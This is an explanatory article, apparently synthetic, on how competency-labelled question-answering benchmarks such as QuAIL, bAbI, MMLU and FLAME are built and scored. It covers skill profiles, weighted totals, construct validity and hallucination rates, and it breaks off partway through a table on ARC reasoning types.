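# Competency-labelled question-answering benchmarks: what they show about a language model, and their limits

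## What is a competency-labelled question set?

A question-answering benchmark is a collection of questions with known answers that researchers use to test a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Each question, together with its accepted answer and any passage it refers to, is called an item. The result is usually one number, the share of items the model answers correctly. A competency-labelled benchmark also records the kind of operation each item is supposed to require, such as counting or working out why something happened. Researchers can then score the model on each operation separately.

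That operation is the competency, and the mark on the item is the competency label. Papers also use "skill", "ability", "capability" or "reasoning type" to mean much the same thing. *Through the Lens of Core Competency* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) took the word from corporate recruitment, where an employer combines several sets of tasks to test one competency in a candidate.

### One passage, three questions

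Here is a passage short enough to hold in the head:

> Sally put the milk in the fridge and went out to the garden. While she was outside, Anne moved the milk to the pantry. Anne then washed the cups. Sally came back into the kitchen.

A benchmark might store three items on it.

| Question | Accepted answer | Competency label |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the milk at the end? | In the pantry | Retrieving a fact |
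| Did Anne wash the cups before or after she moved the milk? | After | Ordering events |
| Where does Sally think the milk is when she comes back? | In the fridge | Tracking a belief |

All three records use the same passage, but their questions require different kinds of reasoning. The answer to the first, the pantry, is stated in the text. The second requires relating two sentences to put the events in order. For the third, the reader has to notice that Sally was outside when the milk moved, and then answer with where she believes it is rather than where it is.

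The story adapts the Sally-Anne experiment, which psychologists have used since 1985 to test whether young children understand that another person can be wrong about the world. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) turned it into a test for computer programs in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*. As in the original, they also asked where the milk really was and where it had been at the beginning, because a program can answer the question about Sally's belief correctly without having followed the story.

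Real records look much like the rows above. *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2020) introduces QuAIL, a benchmark of about 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 800 texts. Each question is labelled with one of nine types. These include facts stated in the text, the order of events, causes, characters' beliefs and how long an event probably lasted. One type covers questions that nobody could answer from the text. According to *Dataset Card for "quail"*, the dataset's description on Hugging Face, each record contains the passage, the question, the answer options, the number of the correct option, the question type and the genre of the text.

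The sample record on that page comes from a work of fiction. The question is what the author thinks about a cousin after the events in the text, and it is labelled "Subsequent_state", the type for questions about what happens after the story. A reader could equally label it as a question about beliefs. Rogers and colleagues knew that the types overlapped, and when a question fitted more than one, they kept the type its writer had intended.

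Other benchmarks differ in how many labels they give each item. *CogToM* (2026), a set of questions about other people's mental states, assigns each question to exactly one sub-capability. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024), Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues had a language model label about 46,000 items step by step, which produced about 690,000 labels, or about fifteen per item. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives a whole benchmark one label, "knowledge-centric" or "reasoning-centric", according to what most of its items demand, but warns that many benchmarks need both.

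All the items that carry the same label form a slice. For example, QuAIL's belief questions are one slice. A slice can also draw on several benchmarks, which is how Moayeri and colleagues use the term. They pooled twelve benchmarks and found 278 skills with at least 100 items each. A slice needs many items because a score on a handful of questions is mostly luck.

### Competency, topic and difficulty

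Benchmarks carry other labels too, and it is easy to take one kind for another.

A topic label records what a question is about. Our three questions share a topic, milk in a kitchen, but differ in competency. Questions on different topics can also require the same competency. For example, a question about the order of battles in a war and one about the order of steps in a recipe both require ordering events. Moayeri and colleagues describe the difference as one between "how" a model must operate and "what" the item addresses.

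In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,737 psychiatry questions in two ways. They classified each question by its content, using the diagnostic categories of ICD-11 (the international classification of diseases), and by the clinical task it requires. Two questions on schizophrenia can therefore share a content label but have different task labels, if one requires a diagnosis and the other a choice of treatment.

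The best-known set of topic labels belongs to MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected from practice exams and other free sources. Its 57 subjects include US history, microeconomics and professional law. Questions within a subject can require quite different skills. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their economics questions as requiring world knowledge, qualitative reasoning, quantitative reasoning or some mixture. One of their high school mathematics examples is to count the whole numbers from 25 to 100, and the next is to sum powers of the imaginary number *i*. A model's score on high school mathematics is therefore not its score on counting. Anyone who wants a counting score has to pick out the counting questions from across the subjects.

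A difficulty label records how often test-takers miss a question, or which test-takers miss it. ARC, a set of 7,787 school science questions, is divided into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set. According to *Question answering* (NLP-progress), the Challenge Set holds only questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one that looked up text and one that counted which words occur together. This sorting doesn't depend on what a question requires, such as counting, and a counting question can be easy or hard.

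Difficulty also depends on who is answering. People find it harder to say what Anne believes about Sally's belief than to say what Sally believes. One of the neural networks that Nematzadeh and colleagues tested often answered the questions about beliefs about beliefs correctly but got the simpler ones wrong.

Some labels mix these kinds. MMLU's "High School Psychology" and "Professional Psychology", for example, each combine a topic with a rough level of difficulty. Calling a label a "competency" also doesn't guarantee that it names one. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), each competency corresponds to a textbook chapter. Chapters usually divide a field by subject matter, so many of those competencies are probably closer to topics in the sense used above.

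### Reading a profile

A model's profile is its set of scores on all the labels. The table below shows part of the profiles of BERT and TriAN, from the experiments of Rogers and colleagues on QuAIL. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. TriAN, from the same year, is a question-answering system that draws on a database of everyday knowledge. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly. Every question has four options, so random guessing would score 25.

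| Model | Facts | Order of events | Beliefs | All nine types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriAN | 55.0 | 55.5 | 43.3 | 54.7 |
| BERT | 55.8 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 55.9 |

Each row shows one model's scores by competency. TriAN scores about equally well on facts and on the order of events, but about 12 points lower on beliefs. BERT's scores vary little across its row. The last column, where the two systems are 1.2 points apart, doesn't show this difference in pattern.

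Comparing scores down a column is safer than comparing them along a row. Both systems answered the same belief questions, so the 11.7-point gap between them cannot be due to one having easier questions. Along a row, the questions change with the label, so if TriAN's score drops on beliefs, the system may be weak there or the writers may have produced harder belief questions. BERT's steady score on the same questions makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because questions can be hard for one system and easy for another.

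Both systems are now very old, but newer models can have uneven profiles too. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) sorts visual puzzles, rather than written questions, by the concept behind each one. Qwen3.5-27B, a recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 83% of the puzzles about finding a centre and 36% of those about telling same from different.

Researchers often compare whole model families, which are groups of models from one developer that share a design or a training lineage. The members may differ in size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes, from 2.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. The three smaller models scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and the largest scored 43.9%. Members may also be successive releases. Moayeri and colleagues compared Claude 3 Opus with its successor, Claude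 3.5 Sonnet, and found the largest improvements on skills related to law.

A model family is useful because its members have much in common. If every size of a model does badly on the same label, the cause is probably something the sizes share, such as their training data, or else the questions. Successive releases are harder to interpret because a developer can change the data, size and training method at the same time, and often publishes little about any of them. Moayeri and colleagues say they cannot explain the strengths and weaknesses they found because they could not see how the companies had trained the models.

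### From a score to a property

Researchers can't directly observe how well a model tracks beliefs, so they infer it from the model's answers. Educational testing has had the same problem with schoolchildren for a century, and its vocabulary applies here. The *Assessment Glossary* of the NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, calls such a property a construct, which is the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure. The test score is only an indirect measure of the construct.

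A score that stands in for a competency can be checked for reliability, which *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines as the consistency of scores across occasions, editions of the test, or people marking it. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) points out that the investigator decides what counts as a repetition. For a language model, repeating the test could mean asking the same questions again, since many models vary their answers from run to run. It could also mean asking new questions with the same label, or retraining the model from scratch and testing it again.

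Text Machine Lab's *Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence (QuAIL)* (2020) reports the results of retraining BERT, after QuAIL was published, from eight random starting points and on eight different divisions of the data. Changing the starting point moved the scores by 1 to 2 points. Across divisions of the data, the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, was between 2 and 5.5 points. The report concludes that the first run gave a wrong impression of BERT on two of the nine question types. Given that spread, the 2.6-point gap between TriAN and BERT on the order of events means very little. The gap on beliefs is more meaningful, because BERT is still at least 12 points ahead in the revised figures.

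A score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a program answers every question about a place with the first place named in the passage. When asked where Sally thinks the milk is, it will always correctly answer "fridge". It would score consistently high on stories like this one without keeping track of what Sally knows. But it would give the wrong answer if asked where the milk is now, or if the story were changed so that Sally stays in the kitchen and watches the milk being moved.

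That program's score lacks construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. They distinguish the phenomenon, the task and the metric, which are easy to confuse. In GSM8K, a popular benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A fault in any link between these can undermine the conclusion. In their review of 445 benchmarks, 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

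Saying that a model scored well on items labelled X is different from saying that it has learned X. The score is about a particular list of questions, and anyone with the answers can check it. The claim that the model has learned X also covers questions nobody has asked yet, and it depends on the label correctly describing what the questions require, which is sometimes doubtful.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, show how much the two claims can differ. In their view, saying that a model has a competence is a claim about every problem that falls under the same rule, including longer and reworded ones. They tested a rule that was about as simple as they could make it. The model reads a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", which together place between 4 and 1,024 people in a line, and then answers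 a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 93.1% right. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" and changed nothing else, its score fell to 70.9%. With the new words, GPT-4.1 answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct in exactly half the cases.

Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that GPT-4.1 had learned to order things. The test could refute that claim, but no finite test could establish it, because there are always longer lines and other wordings. A later model, GPT-5.4, reached 99.9% on the front-and-behind problems when it reasoned at length before answering. Jiang and Zhai then tested it on lines of 2,048 people, in a batch that also varied the presentation more. It got 94% right in the original wording and 65% when the same facts were given in an equivalent wording.

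## What does a single accuracy figure hide?

When every item has exactly one competency label, a model's aggregate accuracy, its share of correct answers over the whole test, is a weighted average of its scores on the slices:

> aggregate accuracy = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + (wₖ × aₖ)

Here k is the number of competencies, a₁ is the model's accuracy on the first slice, and w₁ is the share of the test's items in that slice. The weights add up to 1 and depend only on which questions the test includes, so whoever picks the questions also sets the weights, often without meaning to. The formula needs adjusting when items have several labels, because the slices then overlap.

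Suppose two models take a test with 60 items on retrieving a fact and 40 on causal reasoning. A second test has 30 retrieval items and 70 causal reasoning items.

| Model | Retrieval | Causal reasoning | Total, 60/40 test | Total, 30/70 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

On the first test, A gets 54 points from retrieval (0.6 × 90) and 16 from causal reasoning (0.4 × 40). On the second, it gets 27 from retrieval (0.3 × 90) and 28 from causal reasoning (0.7 × 40). A is now 15 points behind B, though neither model has changed. If w is the share of retrieval items, A's lead over B is 20w − 30(1 − w) points, which is zero only when w is 0.6. With 80 retrieval items and 20 causal ones, A would score 80% and B 70%.

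### The total depends on the mix of questions

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. Its error rate was 34.5% for women with darker skin and only 0.8% for men with lighter skin. It would have scored much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces.

Critics also object to averaging very different tasks. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, counted a task on understanding sports as much as one on causal reasoning in its overall score. Equal weighting is still a choice about how much each task matters, and someone who doesn't care about sports has no reason to accept it.

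Test-makers sometimes change the mix of questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, revised its test of factual knowledge by removing questions that had become too easy. Most models then scored lower, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes to the new set of questions, not to any decline in the models.

If two models take tests with different mixes of questions, the better model can get the lower overall score. Suppose model C scores 90% on retrieval and 50% on causal reasoning, and model D scores 80% and 40%. C gets 58% on a test with 20 retrieval items and 80 causal ones. D gets 72% on a test with 80 retrieval items and 20 causal ones, although C is better at both skills. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

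When two models take the same test, a model that is better on every slice always has the higher total. Its overall lead is the weighted average of its leads on the slices, and an average of positive numbers is positive.

### The total doesn't locate a weakness

A developer who knows only that A and B both scored 70% can't tell that A needs work on causal reasoning. Real models also tie like this. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes FLAME, a system that uses AI models to write multiple-choice questions from textbooks. FLAME's developers tested 12 models, six commercial and six open (anyone can download them).

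One of FLAME's benchmarks has 199 questions on personal finance. The published scores work out to 161 correct answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and also 161 for GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model. They got there differently:

| Competency | Questions | GPT-5.4 correct | GPT-4.1-mini correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and mortgages | 19 | 10 | 16 |
| Life insurance | 18 | 9 | 15 |
| Income tax | 20 | 15 | 12 |
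| Retirement and pensions | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| The other seven | 122 | 107 | 102 |

These slices are small, so luck could explain some of the gaps. Luck is less likely to explain the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that got 45% overall. It correctly answered 17 of 19 questions on building a diversified portfolio, but none of the 19 on debt and mortgages. Guessing at random among the five options would have produced about four correct answers in each set. FLAME bases its wrong options on plausible mistakes, so a model that keeps making the same mistake can do worse than guessing.

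The FLAME paper also compares the ranking of models by average accuracy with their ranking on each competency, separately for commercial and open models. For each comparison it calculates Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With six models and no ties, swapping two adjacent models lowers it from 1 to 0.94.

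| Benchmark | Commercial models, mean / median | Open models, mean / median |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.75 |
| Personal finance | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.70 |

A model with a higher average tends to do better on most competencies, but there are large exceptions. On FLAME's third benchmark, which covers machine learning, Qwen3-32B scored highest overall among the open models, and two of Google's Gemma models scored lowest. That ranking was almost reversed on the 11 questions about algorithmic stability, a topic in learning theory, where Qwen3-32B got one right and the larger Gemma model got eight.

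FLAME's developers conclude that scores on single competencies contain information missing from the average. That is probably true, but the correlations don't show how much. Each compares only six models, and the slices average about 18 questions in personal finance and 34 in corporate finance. With so few questions, chance would change the models' order even if their true order were the same on every competency. It would be fairer to compare these correlations with those from sets of 18 or 34 questions picked at random, regardless of competency, than with 1. Small slices can't be the whole explanation, though, because Moayeri and colleagues found gaps of up to about 20 points on slices of at least 100 items between models whose total scores were within 0.4 points of each other.

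### Neither the total nor the profile identifies the missed items

In the example above, A misses 6 retrieval items and 24 causal ones, and B misses 18 and 12. They might have no missed items in common, in which case someone who always knew which of the two to trust could get all 100 right. They might also share as many as 18, which would limit the best combined score to 82. The two profiles are the same in both cases, so they don't show how many missed items A and B share.

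A single accuracy figure doesn't show which cases a system misses, and those can matter a great deal. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, but failed to detect several cancers that all six had found. Only a case-by-case comparison could reveal this. Burnell made a similar point about the bar exam in VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*. A score in the 90th percentile isn't enough to decide whether to use a model for legal work, because the tasks it failed might be important or common.

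Burnell and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish breakdowns and the result for every item, along with any labels. Other people could then check for weaknesses that the original researchers hadn't thought of, without paying to run the tests again. Item-level results are useful even without labels, because someone else can add them later. Such reporting was rare in 2023. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They attribute this partly to the extra work and partly to researchers' fear that others would find flaws or publish follow-up findings first. HELM, a large benchmark for language models, was an exception, as its developers released the result for every item.

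Burnell and colleagues also warn that breaking results into small groups of questions can produce false findings. FLAME's machine-learning benchmark has 40 competencies, and anyone who searches that many small groups for the biggest gap between two models will find a large one, even if only by chance. They recommend using many varied items, deciding in advance which breakdowns matter, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

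Publishing the questions has a drawback too, because they can end up in the data that developers train new models on. The FLAME paper cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 exactly reproduced a missing answer option from MMLU, the 57-subject test, 57% of the time. One compromise is to publish only some of the questions, as Artificial Analysis does with its factual test. Across 86 models, the average scores on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

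### Totals flatten near 100%

As models improve, their total scores bunch together at the top of the scale and no longer distinguish between the models. A model can also fail every item for one competency and still score 98%, if that competency makes up 2% of the test.

The highest score a model can get by answering every question correctly is often below 100%, because some of the accepted answers are wrong. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* cites error rates of 6.5% for MMLU and 5% for GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. If each of those errors is a wrong accepted answer, a model that got everything right would score about 93.5% on MMLU, and a model that scored 97% would have given some of the wrong answers.

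Removing the easy questions spreads the scores out again, as it did in Artificial Analysis' factual test, but it also changes the weights.

### Accuracy doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from "I don't know"

Ordinary accuracy gives no credit for admitting ignorance or for making up a wrong answer. A model that admits ignorance can therefore have the same total, and the same score on every competency, as one that makes up answers.

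Artificial Analysis measures the difference with what it calls the hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer.

Hallucination rates vary widely among the models at the top of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. According to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in November with about 62 points and had a hallucination rate of 59%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 points but had a rate of 11%.

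The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 on the factual test, which is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With its hallucination rate of 11%, this implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and mostly declined the rest. A model with the same accuracy and a 59% hallucination rate would have answered about 24% wrongly. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the 59% rate, answered more questions correctly than Carbon, so its share of wrong answers was probably somewhat lower than 24%.

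The firm ran Astra at "max" effort and Carbon at "high". These settings control how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and they aren't equivalent across developers. More effort also doesn't always help. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a newer Google model scored 33.4% at high effort on a test about long professional documents, but 28.0% at a higher setting. Part of the gap in hallucination rates may therefore come from the settings.

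The index does account for guessing, but only slightly. It is a weighted average of nine tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The 48-point gap between the two models therefore makes a difference of only 2.4 points in the index, which Astra's results elsewhere more than offset. Someone who needs a model that declines to answer rather than guessing would want a much higher weight.

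The index can also rise while a model gets worse at something. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside Astra, gained 2 points on the index. But on Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents, Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor. The main cause was a 14-point drop on one test, where it left out key facts more often.

### When one number is enough

A total score is more precise than the competency scores it combines because it uses every question. Suppose a model would get 70% right on an endless supply of similar questions. On a test of 100 such questions, the standard error, which is the typical distance between its score and 70% due to chance, is 4.6 points. It is 7.2 points for a competency with 40 questions and 10.8 points for one with 18. To measure each of ten competencies as precisely as the total, a benchmark would need about ten times as many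 questions.

A total is also convenient for someone who has to choose between dozens of models and doesn't yet know what questions will come up. Artificial Analysis concedes that its index may not suit every use, but considers it more useful for comparing models than any other metric. People who know their mix of questions can calculate their own weighted total, but they need the score on each slice to do so, because they can't work those scores out from a published total.

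A single accuracy figure would be enough to rank models if any model that was better at one competency was also better at all the others. The total would then rank the models in the same order as each slice does, whatever the weights, and there would be no pairs like A and B, where each model is better at something. The correlations from FLAME average between 0.64 and 0.84 on the two finance benchmarks, which suggests that real models fit this pattern fairly closely but not completely.

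## How does a question get its competency label?

Researchers either choose a competency label and write questions to fit it, or take existing questions and decide what each one requires. People used to label existing questions, but language models now often do it. A wrong label distorts both the score for the competency the question was assigned to and the score for the one it belongs to.

### Writing questions to fit a label

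In the simplest case, a computer program writes all the questions. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, introduced bAbI, a set of 20 tasks that are each meant to check one skill, so that each failure points to one cause. They found tests based on real stories hard to interpret because a single question may require working out who "she" is, drawing a conclusion and knowing something about everyday life. A wrong answer doesn't show which of these steps failed.

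bAbI's texts come from a small simulated world that works like an old text adventure game. The program keeps a record of where every person and object is, who is carrying what, and whether anyone is hungry. People in this world act on commands such as "go", "get", "drop" and "give". Rules block impossible actions, such as picking up something that somebody else is holding. To produce an item, the program runs a few commands, turns them into English sentences and asks about the state of the world. It then looks up the correct answer in its own records.

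In a sample item from the counting task, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, gets some milk and takes an apple. The question is how many objects Daniel is holding, and the accepted answer is "two".

The label is part of the program's settings. Each task uses only the commands it needs. The first task asks where a person is, so it needs only "go". The second asks where an object is, so it also needs "get" and "drop", and the reader has to combine two facts. Between them, the 20 tasks require a reader to:

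- combine one, two or three facts (three tasks)
- tell who did what to whom, or what is north of what (two tasks)
- answer yes or no, count objects, or list them (three tasks)
- understand "no longer" and "either … or" (two tasks)
- follow pronouns and sentences with two subjects (three tasks)
- put events in order from expressions such as "yesterday" (one task)
- apply a general rule to a case, or guess a rule from a case (two tasks)
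- reason about position, size and routes (three tasks)
- explain why somebody did something (one task)

Some of these labels, such as yes-or-no questions and lists, describe the form of the answer more than a kind of reasoning.

Weston and colleagues took the idea from software testing, where programmers check each part of a program separately before checking them together. They made the tasks as independent as they could, but some build on others. For instance, they list answering yes-or-no questions and combining three facts as prerequisites for the size task, which asks whether a box of chocolates will fit in a suitcase. Besides counting, the counting item requires the reader to notice that Daniel dropped the football.

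A simulation can produce any number of items, and nobody has to check the answers or the labels by hand. But the texts are very artificial. The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a typical task has four people, six places and three objects. Weston and colleagues say the tasks should complement real texts and can't replace them.

QuAIL, the benchmark with nine question types, applies the same idea to real texts. Its title replaces bAbI's "Prerequisite Toy Tasks" with "Prerequisite Real Tasks". Rogers and colleagues chose 200 texts each from fiction, political news, blogs and personal stories. They needed question types that people could ask about any of these texts, and settled on the nine after much experimentation. Besides the types already described, the nine include questions about who a character is and about what a character or thing is like.

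Two paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, read each text and each wrote nine questions, one of every type. In one story, a beast attacks three hunters, and one of them, Ranur, says only that "he" bit him. One question on this text is "Who bit Ranur?", and the answer is the beast. The question is labelled coreference, which means linking a word such as "he" to whoever it stands for.

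Workers didn't always write the type of question the form requested, so Rogers and colleagues tried two ways of checking. For the fiction texts, computer science students edited the questions and checked their types. For the other genres, the online form accepted a question only if it contained one of 10 to 20 keywords for its type. A question about the order of events, for example, had to include a word such as "before", "after" or "when". In samples of 180 questions from each procedure, 11.7% of the student-checked questions had the wrong type, compared with 6.7% of the keyword-checked ones. Problems with answers were more common among the keyword-checked questions, at 16.7%, than among the student-checked ones, at 11.1%.

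Keywords are a crude test of a question's competency. For example, "What was Char holding when he spoke?" contains "when" but isn't about the order of events. Still, checking for keywords was faster than using students, and it led to more varied questions.

The workers also changed what some labels meant. For the coreference type, they were supposed to write questions about pronouns, but about a quarter of their questions were ordinary "who" questions. Rogers and colleagues concluded that "character identity" was a more accurate name for the type. Most of the unanswerable questions were about facts or identities, probably because these were the easiest to write. A system could therefore do well on questions about duration partly by learning that they nearly always have an answer.

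### Textbook chapters and Bloom's taxonomy

In a newer approach, language models write the questions. FLAME, one example, treats each textbook chapter as a competency and groups the chapters into broader areas based on the book's main parts. According to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, a specialist chooses the books and reviews the list of labels, which takes a few hours.

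Each question also gets a level from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to describe what students should be able to do with their knowledge. The American psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues published it in 1956. FLAME uses a revision from 2001, which has six levels:

| Level | What the student does | An example about loans |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recalls a fact | State the formula for monthly payments |
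| Understand | Explains an idea | Explain why a longer loan costs more |
| Apply | Uses a method on a new case | Calculate the payments on a given loan |
| Analyze | Takes something apart and relates the parts | Find out why two similar loans differ in cost |
| Evaluate | Judges by a standard | Decide which loan suits a borrower |
| Create | Produces something new | Design a repayment plan |

FLAME's developers kept only hard questions at the top four levels, because easier ones did little to distinguish between models.

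Many of the questions a model wrote directly from a chapter had little to do with the chapter, so the method now produces the solution before the question. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first summarizes the chapter and notes which ideas depend on which others. It then draws a solution graph, a diagram in which each point is an intermediate result and each arrow is an operation that leads to the next one. Finally, it writes a question that this solution would answer.

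One question with the label "Corporate Securities and Claims" and the level "Apply" describes a company that has issued bonds which their owners can exchange for shares. The company also has $100 million of preferred shares and $400 million of other liabilities. All the bondholders exchange their bonds. The question asks for two ratios: liabilities to assets, and financial debt to capital. The solution graph has nine points, which amount to the following:

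1. The 15 million ordinary shares, at $20 each, are worth $300 million.
2. The 200,000 bonds, each worth 50 shares, come to $200 million.
3. The assets equal the value of all the claims on the company: 300 + 200 + 100 + 400 = $1,000 million.
4. The bonds have become shares, so only the $400 million of liabilities remains, which is 40% of assets.
5. Financial debt, which leaves out items such as unpaid bills, is $200 million. Adding $600 million of shares gives $800 million of capital, so the second ratio is 25%.

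A second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, checks that each step is valid, that the accepted answer follows and that the other options are wrong. It also checks the Bloom level. Checking a written solution is easier than solving the problem from scratch. Using another company's model reduces the risk that the checker will repeat the writer's mistakes. If a question fails the final check, Gemini tries to repair it up to three times before the system discards it.

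Two specialists, one in machine learning and one in finance, then solved two samples of the questions, spending about 24 minutes on each question. One sample was random, and the other contained questions on which at least one of the two strongest models had disagreed with the accepted answer, since a strong model is more likely to disagree with an accepted answer that is wrong.

| Benchmark | Wrong accepted answers, random sample | Wrong accepted answers, sample missed by a strong model |
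|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 of 100 | 1 of 15 |
| Corporate finance | 0 of 80 | 0 of 47 |
| Personal finance | 0 of 22 | 1 of 26 |

These rates are low, although a random sample of 22 questions can't rule out a true error rate of around 10%. They also concern the answers, not the labels. The specialists found every question relevant to its chapter, which gives some support to the competency labels. There is less support for the difficulty labels, because all the questions were supposed to be hard but the specialists found that they ranged from easy to hard. Only the checking model examined the Bloom levels.

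Even a correct chapter label leaves out part of what a question requires. A model could get the question about the bonds wrong because it counts preferred shares as debt, a distinction the chapter covers, or because it makes an arithmetic mistake.

The main advantage of writing questions to fit a label is even coverage. FLAME used another model, GPT-5-mini, to sort the questions of three existing finance benchmarks into its own 20 corporate finance competencies. On a scale where 1 means that every competency has the same number of questions, FLAME scored 0.997 and the other benchmarks scored between 0.60 and 0.84. The comparison favors FLAME, because the other benchmarks' writers had no reason to follow the chapters of that textbook, but it does show how uneven a set of questions can be when nobody has planned it around the labels.

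Questions cost about 28 cents each to write, both for QuAIL, which used people, and for FLAME, which used models. QuAIL's workers received $2.50 for nine questions, and the model fees for FLAME's 1,854 questions came to $515. Neither figure includes the cost of later checks by students or specialists.

### People label existing questions

Labels for existing benchmarks at first came from people who read the questions one by one. Sugawara, Kido and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension*, had four annotators label questions from six datasets. These included children's stories, Wikipedia articles, technical documents and news. The annotators used a list of 13 skills:

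| Skill | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|
| Object tracking | Follow several people or things at once |
| Mathematical reasoning | Work with numbers and quantities |
| Coreference resolution | Work out who or what a word such as "they" stands for |
| Logical reasoning | Handle "if", "not", "all" and similar words |
| Analogy | Understand metaphors and related figures of speech |
| Causal relation | Follow a cause that words such as "because" make explicit |
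| Spatiotemporal relation | Relate things or events in space or time |
| Ellipsis | Supply something that the text leaves out |
| Bridging | Connect statements through knowledge of words and grammar |
| Elaboration | Connect statements through general knowledge, such as how families work |
| Meta-knowledge | Use knowledge about the writer, the reader or the kind of text |
| Schematic clause relation | Understand sentences with several clauses |
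| Punctuation | Understand dashes, brackets, quotation marks and so on |

The annotators saw the passage, the question and the accepted answer. They marked the sentences a reader would need to answer the question, then chose every skill the reader would use to get from those sentences to the answer. They could also mark a question as nonsense.

One item comes from MCTest, a set of children's stories. Sara wants to play on a baseball team but has never hit a ball, so she and her father go to the park to practice. The question is why Sara was practicing, and the answer is that she wanted to play on a team. Sugawara and colleagues say that answering takes at least three skills. The reader has to connect her wish with the trip to the park (causal relation), understand that "they" are Sara and her father (coreference resolution), and see that the "team" in the answer is the baseball team (ellipsis).

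They contrast it with a question about a Wikipedia article on the United Methodist Church. The article is written for adults, but the question repeats one of its sentences almost word for word, so the reader only has to find that sentence. They measured a question's difficulty by counting the skills needed to answer it, and across the six datasets this was only weakly related to the difficulty of the text.

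The list takes the standard terms "ellipsis" and "coreference" from linguistics, and "bridging" and "elaboration" from psychological research into reading. In psychology, bridging means connecting a sentence to something earlier in the text, and elaboration means connecting it to outside knowledge. Sugawara and colleagues instead distinguish the two by whether the reader uses knowledge of language (bridging) or knowledge of the world (elaboration). Results on "bridging" in two papers can therefore refer to different skills.

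An advantage of labelling afterwards is that the questions were written for other reasons and haven't been simplified to fit a list of skills. As a result, they usually need more than one skill. *Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension* (2017), a companion paper by Sugawara and two colleagues, reports the same for MCTest. However, the labels leave out the skill of finding the relevant sentences because the annotators began by picking those out, a limitation the authors acknowledge.

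School science questions need a different list of competencies because they come without a passage and require some knowledge of science. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), the paper that introduced the ARC science questions, sorted a sample of 100 by the knowledge and reasoning they seemed to require. It gave an example of each type but no definitions. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) revised the types and defined them in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*.

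Their list has seven kinds of knowledge: definitions, basic facts, causes and processes, purposes, algebra, experiments, and physical models, which means a picture of how things are arranged or move. It has nine kinds of reasoning:

| Reasoning type | What it involves | Example, in brief |
|---|---|---|
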